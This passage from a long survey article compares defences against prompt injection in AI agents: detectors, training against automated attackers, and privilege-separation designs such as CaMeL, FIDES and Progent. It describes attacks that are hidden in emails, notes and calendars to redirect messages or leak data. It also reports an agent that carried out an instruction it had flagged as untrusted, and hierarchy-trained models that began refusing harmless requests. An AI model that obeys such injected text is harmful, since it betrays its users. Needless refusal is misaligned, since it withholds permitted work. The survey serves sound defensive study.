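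AttriGuard checks only tool calls, so it doesn't cover an injection that biases a written review. It also doesn't cover cases where the user hands over the decision completely, for example by telling the agent to do everything on a to-do list that an attacker can edit, because the user's request then supports the attacker's action.

In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison but over several steps, because an injection may affect an action long after the agent reads it. When an action turns out to depend on suspicious content, their software cleans that content, revises the action and continues the task. On AgentDojo, they recorded no successful attacks, and the agents completed an average of 76% of user tasks while under attack.

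### Results on the same agent tasks

He et al. tested AttriGuard and six other screening methods on AgentDojo against four static attacks. The first two columns of figures show the average attack success rate, and the last shows the average time per task under one of the attacks.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Seconds per task (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 15.5% | 11.5 |
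| Protect AI | 3.6% | 3.9% | 8.6 |
| Prompt Guard | 9.6% | 11.2% | 10.1 |
| PIGuard | 0.9% | 0.6% | 6.7 |
| DataSentinel | 14.0% | 11.8% | 25.8 |
| PromptArmor | 0.5% | 1.1% | 21.1 |
| MELON | 0.3% | 10.5% | 16.6 |
| AttriGuard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.4 |

Tasks finished slightly sooner with the three small classifiers than without them, which He and colleagues attribute to the agent having less text to process. This supports the claim that screening takes little computing time. The methods that call another large model or run the agent again took longer, and AttriGuard nearly tripled the time per task.

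DataSentinel did far worse here than in its own evaluation, which suggests that its results on text-processing tasks don't carry over to agents with tools. MELON worked almost perfectly with Gemini, but with Llama it stopped only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It depends on the agent making the same injected call in both runs, so it may find no match if the agent is less consistent.

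The table also appears to contradict Meta's own comparison on AgentDojo, in which Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks and Protect AI's detector only 22.2%. The results probably differ mainly because the tests used different thresholds. Meta compared the detectors at settings that each reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%, whereas He and colleagues used each developer's recommended configuration. In their test, Protect AI's detector stopped more attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed with no attack present fell from 58% to 33%. It fell to 40% with Prompt Guard and 35% with PIGuard.

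All the attacks in the table were static. He et al. found that several of the defences, including MELON and PromptArmor, did much worse against attackers who could adapt to them.

### Screening for a model that already resists

The evidence most favourable to screening comes from products that combine it with a model trained to resist injection. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with a program that combined known attack techniques and made 100 attempts in each environment. With no safeguards beyond the model's own training, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The extension's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic had improved both the classifiers and how the system guides the model after they detect an attack, so the reduction can't be attributed to the classifiers alone.

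The safeguards also helped older models. On Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate fell from 13.8% with no safeguards to 10.7% with the original ones and 2.0% with the improved ones. Sonnet 4 with the new safeguards was much harder to attack than the newer Opus 4.5 without them. A provider can add this kind of protection without replacing the model its users already have.

A detector can be useful even if it misses many attacks. If a detector catches 80% of injections and the model resists 90%, only 2% get past both, provided their failures are independent. The failures are likely to overlap, however, because an injection that looks like an ordinary business request may get past both for the same reason. Anthropic considers even a 1% success rate a meaningful risk, and it doesn't rely on classifiers and model training alone to protect its agents.

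## The case for training models to rank their sources

Most detectors judge a passage in isolation, but an ordinary request can be an attack simply because a stranger wrote it. The model receives both the user's messages and the stranger's text, labelled by source. Supporters of training want to teach the model to use this information, so that it ignores the stranger's request and still finishes the user's task.

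OpenAI, which published the instruction hierarchy in 2024, now trains its models against an automated attacker. Its announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), describes a cycle in which "today’s models can be used to make tomorrow’s models more robust". Anthropic also rewards its models during training for resisting malicious inputs. Google has tested ways to mark untrusted text for Gemini, and university groups have published training methods for open models.

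Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, write that training is usually considered the most reliable defence because it builds resistance into the model instead of relying on an external wrapper. They add that it has been reliable only against the kinds of attack used in training, a weakness that newer methods try to correct.

### What the model has to get right

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the model's job into three stages. The model must find the instructions in its context, work out which ones a higher-ranked source overrides, and produce a response that follows only the rest. It can fail at the last stage even after getting the first two right.

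Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study, express the ranking as a way of narrowing down the acceptable responses. *B*₀ is the set of all possible responses. The rule then takes the roles in order (system, developer, user, tool), and *C*ᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*:

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if at least one response is in both sets; otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁

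Suppose a developer requires answers in English, and a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to answer in French. The model can't follow both instructions, so the rule discards the one in the page. But if the page instead contains an instruction to email the summary to a stranger, the model could write the summary in English and also send the email. The rule excludes this only if the user's request is read as forbidding unrelated actions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* therefore also counts an instruction as conflicting if it goes beyond what higher-ranked sources have authorised. The model then has to judge the scope of the user's request, which is harder than spotting a contradiction.

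### Marking untrusted text and repeating the request

Developers can make sources easier to distinguish without retraining the model. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024), a Microsoft study, describes techniques for marking text, called spotlighting. In each version, the developer uses the system message to explain the marking and tell the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

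- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so that the mark runs all the way through.
- Encoding converts the text into a standard code such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

On GPT-3.5 Turbo, telling the model to ignore instructions in a document barely changed the attack success rate, and adding delimiters roughly halved it. Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns the symbols can insert them too. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised documents, datamarking cut the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well.

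These were static tests on models from 2023, and the attacks were all variations of a simple instruction to reply with a keyword. Google later tried a version of the defence for Gemini that inserted a mark after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that it worked mainly by disrupting how the model split the attacker's trigger phrases into tokens. So the marks may have helped more by garbling the attack than by showing the model where the text came from. Google expected the method to work less well against attacks in some languages.

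Another technique, often called the sandwich defence, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the attacker's instruction is no longer the most recent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both this technique and spotlighting against six adaptive attacks. On the open model Qwen3-4B, spotlighting reduced the average attack success rate from 32.1% to 28.3%, and the sandwich defence reduced it to 16.3%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell from 14.2% to 12.5% with spotlighting and to 7.1% with the sandwich defence.

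Repetition also helped GPT-5 Mini in Guo and colleagues' tests. But after they trained the model to follow the hierarchy, repetition and similar additions brought small gains at best and did more damage to its other abilities.

### The first trained defences

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to a flaw in early payphones, which sent control signals over the same channel as the caller's voice. Callers could get free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone, which a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce. Telephone companies eventually fixed the flaw by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

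StruQ gives developers one input for the prompt and another for the data. Its software removes anything in the data that could imitate its reserved tokens, then uses those tokens to join the two inputs. The model still receives a single sequence, so it has to learn what the separation means. The researchers trained it on ordinary examples and on examples where the data contained an extra instruction and the correct answer did not follow it.

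StruQ reduced the success rate of every manually written attack to below 2%, but it was less effective against computer-optimised attacks. On Llama, an attack that used a language model to refine its wording succeeded 9% of the time, down from 97%, while one that used the target model's internal calculations to choose its tokens still succeeded 58% of the time.

Wallace and colleagues extended the idea to several ranks, using two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, placed them in messages of different rank, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

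The training examples for indirect injections came from recordings of a model browsing the web. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, inserted misleading instructions into the search results. The correct answer to each altered example was the answer to the original search results.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though they had left jailbreaks out of the training data. This suggests that the model had learned something more general than a list of attacks. However, it also began to refuse some harmless requests. OpenAI later deployed the method in GPT-4o mini.

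Both StruQ and the original hierarchy training taught the model mainly by showing it the right answer. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argue that this is not enough. A language model can produce so many different responses that making the right one more likely may hardly affect a particular wrong one. SecAlign therefore trains on preference pairs, which contain one response to prefer and one to avoid. The following pair is adapted from their paper:

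| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Developer's instruction | Write a Python function for the task provided |
| Data | Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist? |
| Preferred response | Code that tests whether a number is prime |
| Rejected response | A statement that dinosaurs are extinct |

The question about dinosaurs and its answer come from another example in the same public dataset. The researchers can therefore generate pairs automatically, without asking people to judge the responses.

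For an input *x* with preferred response *g* and rejected response *r*, training minimises

*L* = −log σ(β log[*p*(*g*|*x*)/*p*₀(*g*|*x*)] − β log[*p*(*r*|*x*)/*p*₀(*r*|*x*)])

where *p* is the probability under the model being trained, *p*₀ is the probability under the original model, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely, or the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model. In a comparison on Llama-7B, StruQ reduced the average log probability of the rejected responses to about −140, and SecAlign reduced it to about −300.

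With SecAlign, the strongest optimised attacks succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 27% and 45% with StruQ. SecAlign did not lower the models' scores on a general test of response quality. An attack counted as successful if the response began with a particular word, and the test did not involve agents with tools. The SecAlign team later used an improved version of the method to build Meta SecAlign, an open model with 70 billion parameters.

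*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) develops preference training further. It gives the model two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs a Python program for each to produce the preferred and rejected responses.

But a model can learn to recognise the attacks in its training data without learning the general rule. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the attacker's goal looked like part of a normal workflow and took effect only after several reasonable steps. They kept the goal, the injection's location and the targeted tool the same, but the attacks' success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 6.2% to 20.8%. Attackers also broke many earlier trained defences by adapting to them, as a later section explains.

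### Training against an attacker that changes

Recent methods generate new attacks while the model is training. For IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues wrote tasks with simple rules that a short program could check, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking model sent messages to the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised them based on which ones made it break the rule. The researchers then trained GPT-5 Mini on the results. The tasks had to be simple so that a failure would mean the model had mishandled the conflict between instructions, rather than that the task was too difficult.

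Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the trained model, offered bonuses for success, and let them revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5 Mini and 11.7% against the trained version. Having the trained model check its own answers for violations reduced the success rate to 7.1%. In these tasks the attacker wrote a lower-ranked message in a conversation, so the results apply most clearly to direct prompt injection. On a static benchmark of injections against agents, the model's resistance rose from 44% to 100%.

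OpenAI's next system, GPT-Red (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), also trains the attacker. One attacking model competes against a varied group of defending models. The attacker can usually edit only one tool result or a few ordinary files, but it can test drafts on the defender before submitting its attack. It receives a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders receive one for resisting and finishing the user's task. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow range of strategies.

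OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red, its automated attacker, as on some of its largest post-training runs. On a copy of the scenarios from an earlier competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for the human participants.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the same competition scenarios, GPT-Red's average success rate against the new model was below 4%. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that used forged reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. It did less well on especially strong attacks and on datasets OpenAI had left out of the training, including agentic coding, where it resisted between more than half and 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

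OpenAI ran these evaluations itself, and many of them used the same attacker that supplied the training data. GPT-Red also had less training on images, longer conversations and jailbreaks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

Three academic teams have published related methods for smaller open models. In each case, the team that developed the defence also ran the attacks.

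| Method and model | Test | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETA, Qwen3-4B | Six adaptive attacks on 40 cases | 32.1% | 2.92% |
| RETA, Llama-3.1-8B | Six adaptive attacks on 40 cases | 14.2% | 3.75% |
| CoER, Qwen3.5-9B | Attacker from the team's own training, 1,187 cases | 41.3% | 0.22% |
| CoER, Qwen3.5-9B | Attacks written by GPT-5.4, 949 cases | 37.4% | 14.1% |
| CoDeL | Three benchmarks | 36.4% | 4.2% |

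#### RETA

He, Wang and colleagues developed RETA after finding that more attacks do not necessarily make better training data. In a pilot experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B on injections from an automated attacker that had come to rely on two templates. After this training, an unfamiliar kind of attack succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

RETA therefore rewards its attacker for variety as well as success. A language model summarises the strategy behind each injection and scores, from 1 to 5, how well previously collected strategies explain it. The attacker receives a larger reward for a lower score.

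The defending model learns to write a short check before each tool call. In the check, the model must identify any attempt to redirect it and explain why the call follows from the user's task. Rewording an injection doesn't change the user's task, so the model can still compare the call with that task.

RETA's averages in the table correspond to 7 successful attacks out of 240 on Qwen and 9 out of 240 on Llama. Meta SecAlign's figures were 30 and 12, so on Llama only three fewer attacks succeeded against RETA. On Qwen, RETA completed the user's task in 55.8% of the attacked runs, compared with 69.2% for Meta SecAlign. In some of RETA's failures, the model wrote that an instruction was untrusted but then carried it out.

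He, Wang and colleagues did not test attacks that persist across sessions or work through stored memory. They also did not compare RETA with designs that restrict what an agent can do.

#### CoER

In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) let the attacker inject text at several points in one task and revise each attempt after seeing how the agent responded to the previous one. They train the attacker and defender together, mixing in older versions of both so that the defender doesn't forget earlier attacks. Finally, they use the trained attackers against two stronger models and teach the defender to imitate the runs in which those models completed the task safely.

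On the main test, training the two sides together reduced the attack success rate from 41.3% to 25.8%, and the final step reduced it to 0.22%. But when GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks for an outside benchmark, AgentLAB, the final step reduced the rate only from 15.8% to 14.1%. The near-zero result therefore seems to depend partly on the attacks and tasks resembling those in training.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also trained a new attacker against the finished model, and its success rate never exceeded 0.59%. But this attacker had the same base model as the defender, and the researchers note that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses that theirs missed. They have not tested larger models or injections in images.

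#### CoDeL

CoDeL concentrates on delayed attacks like those in Yang and colleagues' rewriting experiment. It measures an attack's delay as

Λ = *t*(deviation) − *t*(injection)

where the two times are the step at which the agent first starts working for the attacker and the step at which it read the injection. In each round of training, a search program looks for attacks that succeed after a long delay, and the defender trains on them. The defender gains 2 points for refusing an attack and loses 8 for carrying it out. It separately gains 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting a step, so it can't get a good score just by refusing to work.

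With CoDeL, agents completed the user's task in 83.1% of attacked runs, compared with 60.2% for the best competing defence. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on three mainstream benchmarks, but Yang and colleagues criticise such benchmarks for using obvious injections. A test in which someone tries to defeat the finished model would provide stronger evidence.

### Building the source into the model's calculations

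All these training methods depend on the model reading the role markers correctly, which models often fail to do. Some researchers instead attach the role to every token. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Wu and others to learn a second list for each role and add it to the embedding. The word "forward" would then have a different embedding in a web page than in a user's request.

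Role embeddings resemble datamarking, except that the mark is a set of numbers the software adds without altering the text. An attacker who controls the words on the page can't type or choose those numbers. The model still has to learn to give the marked text less authority. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues could not compare the method with SecAlign because the method's developers had not released an official implementation.

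Developers can also adjust each source's influence while the model is running. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, observe that leading models often violate the hierarchy, and propose V-Steer, which requires no training. A model's attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. V-Steer finds the heads in which lower-ranked text has more influence than higher-ranked text, then strengthens the stored values for the higher-ranked text and weakens those for the conflicting text.

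In controlled tests where instructions from different roles conflicted, V-Steer raised the share of responses that followed the higher-ranked instruction from under 18% to as much as 92%, with almost no loss of speed, in models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Like activation probes, the method needs access to the values a model computes internally. A high score on these tests doesn't show that the method would withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

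### How models settle conflicts between ranks

Models can learn to favour certain roles even without special training. *When Context Gets Root* points out that training data now contains many recorded conversations in which the assistant almost always obeys the system message. A model trained on them will tend to do the same, and its own conversations may later become training data. The model learns which roles assistants usually obey, but not necessarily how to apply a ranking it hasn't seen before.

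An agent may need more ranks than the usual four roles provide. For example, a company might want its own policies to outrank a user's settings, and those settings to outrank the user's latest message. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts preference training to five ranks, from platform rules down to tool results. Any two ranks can conflict, so the model has to handle ten combinations. With *k* ranks there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 combinations, so collecting examples of all of them becomes harder as *k* grows.

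*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) attaches a privilege number to each instruction instead of using a fixed list of roles, so a single message can contain instructions of different rank. A model that had learned the general rule would need only the order of the numbers, but in the paper's tests, changing the numbers affected the models' behaviour even when the order stayed the same.

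## The case for limiting what a deceived model can do

Screening and training are meant to stop injected instructions from deceiving the model. Supporters of privilege separation assume that some injections will succeed anyway, so they build agents in which the part that reads untrusted content cannot take or choose sensitive actions. Ordinary software applies fixed rules to determine which actions the agent may take, so an attacker can't change the result by rewording an email.

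In a post for the NCSC, David C advises designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do, rather than just trying to keep malicious text away from it, because a language model is an inherently confusable deputy. He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a stranger who emails a company has no right to read its files or send messages in its name, so a model that has read the stranger's email should not be able to do either.

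Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains why better detection would not be enough. In application security, Willison calls catching 99% of attacks "a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. Willison welcomes CaMeL, a system from researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, as the first credible defence that did not simply add more AI. CaMeL's developers likewise say that its security comes from the design of the system around the model, not from the model's training.

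### Least privilege and integrity

The main ideas date from the 1970s, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program has only the access it needs for its job. Biba's integrity model of 1977 gives every program and piece of data a level of trustworthiness. A program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level, and no program may alter anything above its own level. Under these rules, an agent that reads a stranger's email drops to a lower level and can no longer authorise a payment. A reference monitor, which Anderson described in 1972, enforces such rules by checking every access. The monitor must be tamper-proof and small enough for people to verify.

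The software must remove an agent's privileges early enough to prevent a leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, an injection causes no additional leak if the software withdraws every tool the injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted content, and never restores them. If the agent reads an email and then a secret before losing its email tool, an instruction injected in the email can make it send the secret while it still has the tool. But withdrawing the tool as soon as the agent reads the email also prevents it from replying.

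### The two-model design

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a way for an assistant to process untrusted text and still use its tools. The design divides the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the process is as follows:

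1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as $VAR1. It tells the privileged model the name but not the contents.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the resulting summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

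If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model can't delete anything. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if it can verify that the answer is harmless, for example because it is one of a fixed set of categories.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An injected instruction could also deceive the user by making the quarantined model write a summary that persuades them to copy private data into an attacker's website.

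### Six design patterns

Two years later, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, developed the approach into a set of designs for different applications. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents that can do only certain kinds of task. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

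| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an injection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing, if the injection is in a tool result |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted content | The contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
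| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads untrusted text | The values or summaries taken from the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the untrusted data | The data the program processes |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The action the model chose before the removal |

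Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest map-reduce and the two-model design for screening CVs. If an isolated model reads each CV, a sentence hidden in one can't affect the other candidates' results or make the system send an email. It may still improve that candidate's own result and so influence the hiring decision.

### One task in CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. In the two-model design, the quarantined model extracts both. If an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The steps of the plan stay the same and the privileged model never sees the address, so it still tells the controller to send the document, which goes to the attacker.

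CaMeL's developers identified this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In their system, a planner turns the user's request into a program written in a restricted form of Python. A simplified program for this task might look like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address", notes)
name = ask_quarantined("document Bob requested", notes)
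document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The system then handles the task in five steps:

1. The planner, a privileged model, writes the whole program from the user's request. It never receives the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the second and third lines, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools. The program can require an answer in a particular form, such as an email address.
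3. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it is no more trusted than they are.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. In this example, the policy always permits a search of the notes but permits an email only to a trusted recipient.
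5. If the address is one the user's policy already trusts, the interpreter sends the email. Otherwise, it asks the user to approve it.

If the notes contain an order to forward the user's inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no email tool and can't add a line to the program. If the model returns the attacker's address, the interpreter stops and prompts the user. The attacker could still change the document's name so Bob receives the wrong file, unless another policy restricts who may read that file.

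According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. That threat model, the set of attacks its designers try to prevent, does not include misleading text in an answer. The design may also improve privacy. Willison explains that extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small quarantined model on the user's own device could do it. The company that runs the planner would then never receive the user's documents.

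CaMeL's developers also found that their system can leak information through side channels, which reveal data indirectly. In one, an attacker causes an error that depends on a private value, then learns something about the value from whether the program stops.

### Labels in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed FIDES at Microsoft and described it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that FIDES, like CaMeL, implements the two-model design. But the FIDES planner can choose its next tool call after each result, so it doesn't have to write a complete program in advance. Software tracks the information that influenced each choice.

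FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which shows whether it is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which shows who may read it. When an agent combines two texts *x* and *y*, the software works out the labels of the result:

readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another. Then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. If the same groups could edit the reports, any of the four people could have influenced the summary.

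The software can apply two rules before a tool call. The integrity rule permits a consequential action only if trusted information led to it. The confidentiality rule permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. In the example, an agent couldn't send the summary to Ana, even in response to an injected instruction.

Strict labelling would soon make an agent useless, because one untrusted email in the planner's context would make all its later decisions untrusted. FIDES therefore stores such an email in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. If the planner needs a fact from the email, a quarantined model can answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no to whether the email is a meeting request. A policy might let that answer influence an action because the attacker controls only one bit of information, but the developer still has to decide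 which actions are safe to base on it.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Injections succeeded when the policy checks were turned off, so hiding text from the planner was not enough by itself. Costa and colleagues report that, with the checks on, an agent using GPT-4o completed 8% more tasks on average with FIDES than with a basic planner. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, the difference was 16%.

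FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data. If the policy is correct, the agent can't copy a confidential sales figure into a public message. But if the agent posts a routine message only when sales are high, someone who sees the message can infer something about the figure. Preventing all such inferences would require blocking nearly every public action after the agent reads anything confidential.

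### Rules in Progent

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), software checks an agent's tool calls against a policy that lists the tools the agent may use and the arguments it may give them, and blocks every call that doesn't match. The paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, the policy permits only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, so the agent needs more tools.

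A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An injection might deceive this model too, so a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares each new policy *P*′ with the current policy *P*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that *P* permits, the new policy takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The software can narrow a rule without approval, for example by changing one that permits messages to anyone into one that permits messages only to Alice. Any other change goes to an approver, which can be a person or an automatic setting. Allowing the agent to post on Slack would need approval, and so would an injected request to email the inbox to a stranger. The set of permitted calls therefore can't grow without approval, a guarantee Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

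On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on the tasks completed. But the approver in this test automatically accepted every proposed policy expansion, so the result mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. It does not test Progent's guarantee, which depends on someone being able to refuse an expansion. The rate was 2.5% when the initial policy stayed unchanged throughout each task, and zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

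An approval also has to be specific. Dongol describes an agent that needs permission for each email, but the permission only unlocks the email tool for one use. An injected instruction can make the agent spend that use on sending private data, and the software then blocks the reply the user approved. If the user instead approves the exact recipient and text, an injected call with a different recipient or text fails.

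The three systems' guarantees cover different things:

| System | What the software checks | What it can guarantee | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The source and permitted readers of each value | Untrusted text cannot add steps to the program or supply a value the policy forbids | Correct policies and sources |
| FIDES | The labels on a decision and its data | Untrusted text cannot trigger a forbidden action, and secrets cannot flow directly to people who may not read them | Correct policies and labels |
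| Progent | The tool's name and arguments | The set of permitted calls cannot grow without approval | A sound initial policy and a careful approver |

Progent does not track where a tool call's arguments came from. If a rule permits payments to any account, Progent will permit a payment to an account number from a forged invoice. CaMeL or FIDES could block the payment because the number came from an untrusted document. However, developers can place Progent between an existing agent and its tools without rebuilding the agent.

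### False facts and harmful text

Privilege separation restricts what an agent does with data, but it can't ensure that the data is true. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can't change the recipient or add another email, but it can rewrite the entire schedule. Similarly, an attacker can persuade a shopping agent to choose one permitted product over another. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from Progent's scope because the agent never exceeds the privileges it needs.

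An attacker may also target the user. All three systems control actions, but none prevents a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. CaMeL's developers state that they do not address this problem. FIDES normally treats a reply to the user as harmless, although Costa and colleagues note that developers can check replies too. If a user reads a false summary and then makes a payment by hand, the agent's software has no tool call to block.

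### Policies that somebody has to write

A security policy can permit too much or too little. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them. Narisetty and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in labels, since FIDES treats a source as trusted if the developer forgets to label it. Most designs also trust whatever the user types, including text the user has copied from an attacker's page.

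CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain policies, and that users who are asked for approval too often may start accepting every request. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such policies difficult even for specialists and hopes for good default settings.

Policies written for one set of tools may be of little use with another. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison because adapting its interpreter and benchmark-specific policies would have meant replacing the core of the defence. It also left out ROPE, which checks whether sensitive arguments can be traced to the user, because ROPE would have needed new security rules for all 349 of the benchmark's environments.

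*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adapted Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL to agents that work by typing commands to an operating system. Neither measurably reduced attacks on any of five models. With Progent, the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%. By contrast, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, which relies on training, cut the rate from 29.6% to 7.8%. The paper limits its conclusion to its own adaptations. One likely difficulty is that a tool for sending email has a labelled field for the recipient, whereas a typed command can send data out in many different ways. A guarantee for one kind of agent therefore may not carry over to another.

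### Tasks that depend on what the page says

CaMeL can set its program in advance because the user's request determines the steps. If the user instead asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the planner can't know the steps until something reads the list. The agent then has to let untrusted text determine its actions, ask the user about each one, or leave the work undone. Narisetty and colleagues consider this the deepest open problem for such defences.

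In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tasks by how much of the task the user left outside content to determine. Attacks on undefended agents succeeded most often when the user left the choice of action open. Progent and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of task. But for many of the open-ended tasks, Progent's policy permitted only tools that read data. This stopped the attacker from changing anything, but it would also have stopped the agent from carrying out a legitimate instruction that required a change.

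Other defences have the same problem. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more changeable tasks, most of the defences tested with GPT-4o kept attack success rates very low by blocking legitimate work as well as attacks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that defences that separate instructions from data make an agent less useful when its user wants it to act on the data.

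An agent that adds meeting requests to a calendar has to read each email to decide whether to act, but its designer can restrict it to adding one event, without sending invitations or deleting anything. An attacker could then create a false appointment but could not make the agent delete the user's emails.

### The June 2026 evaluation of Progent

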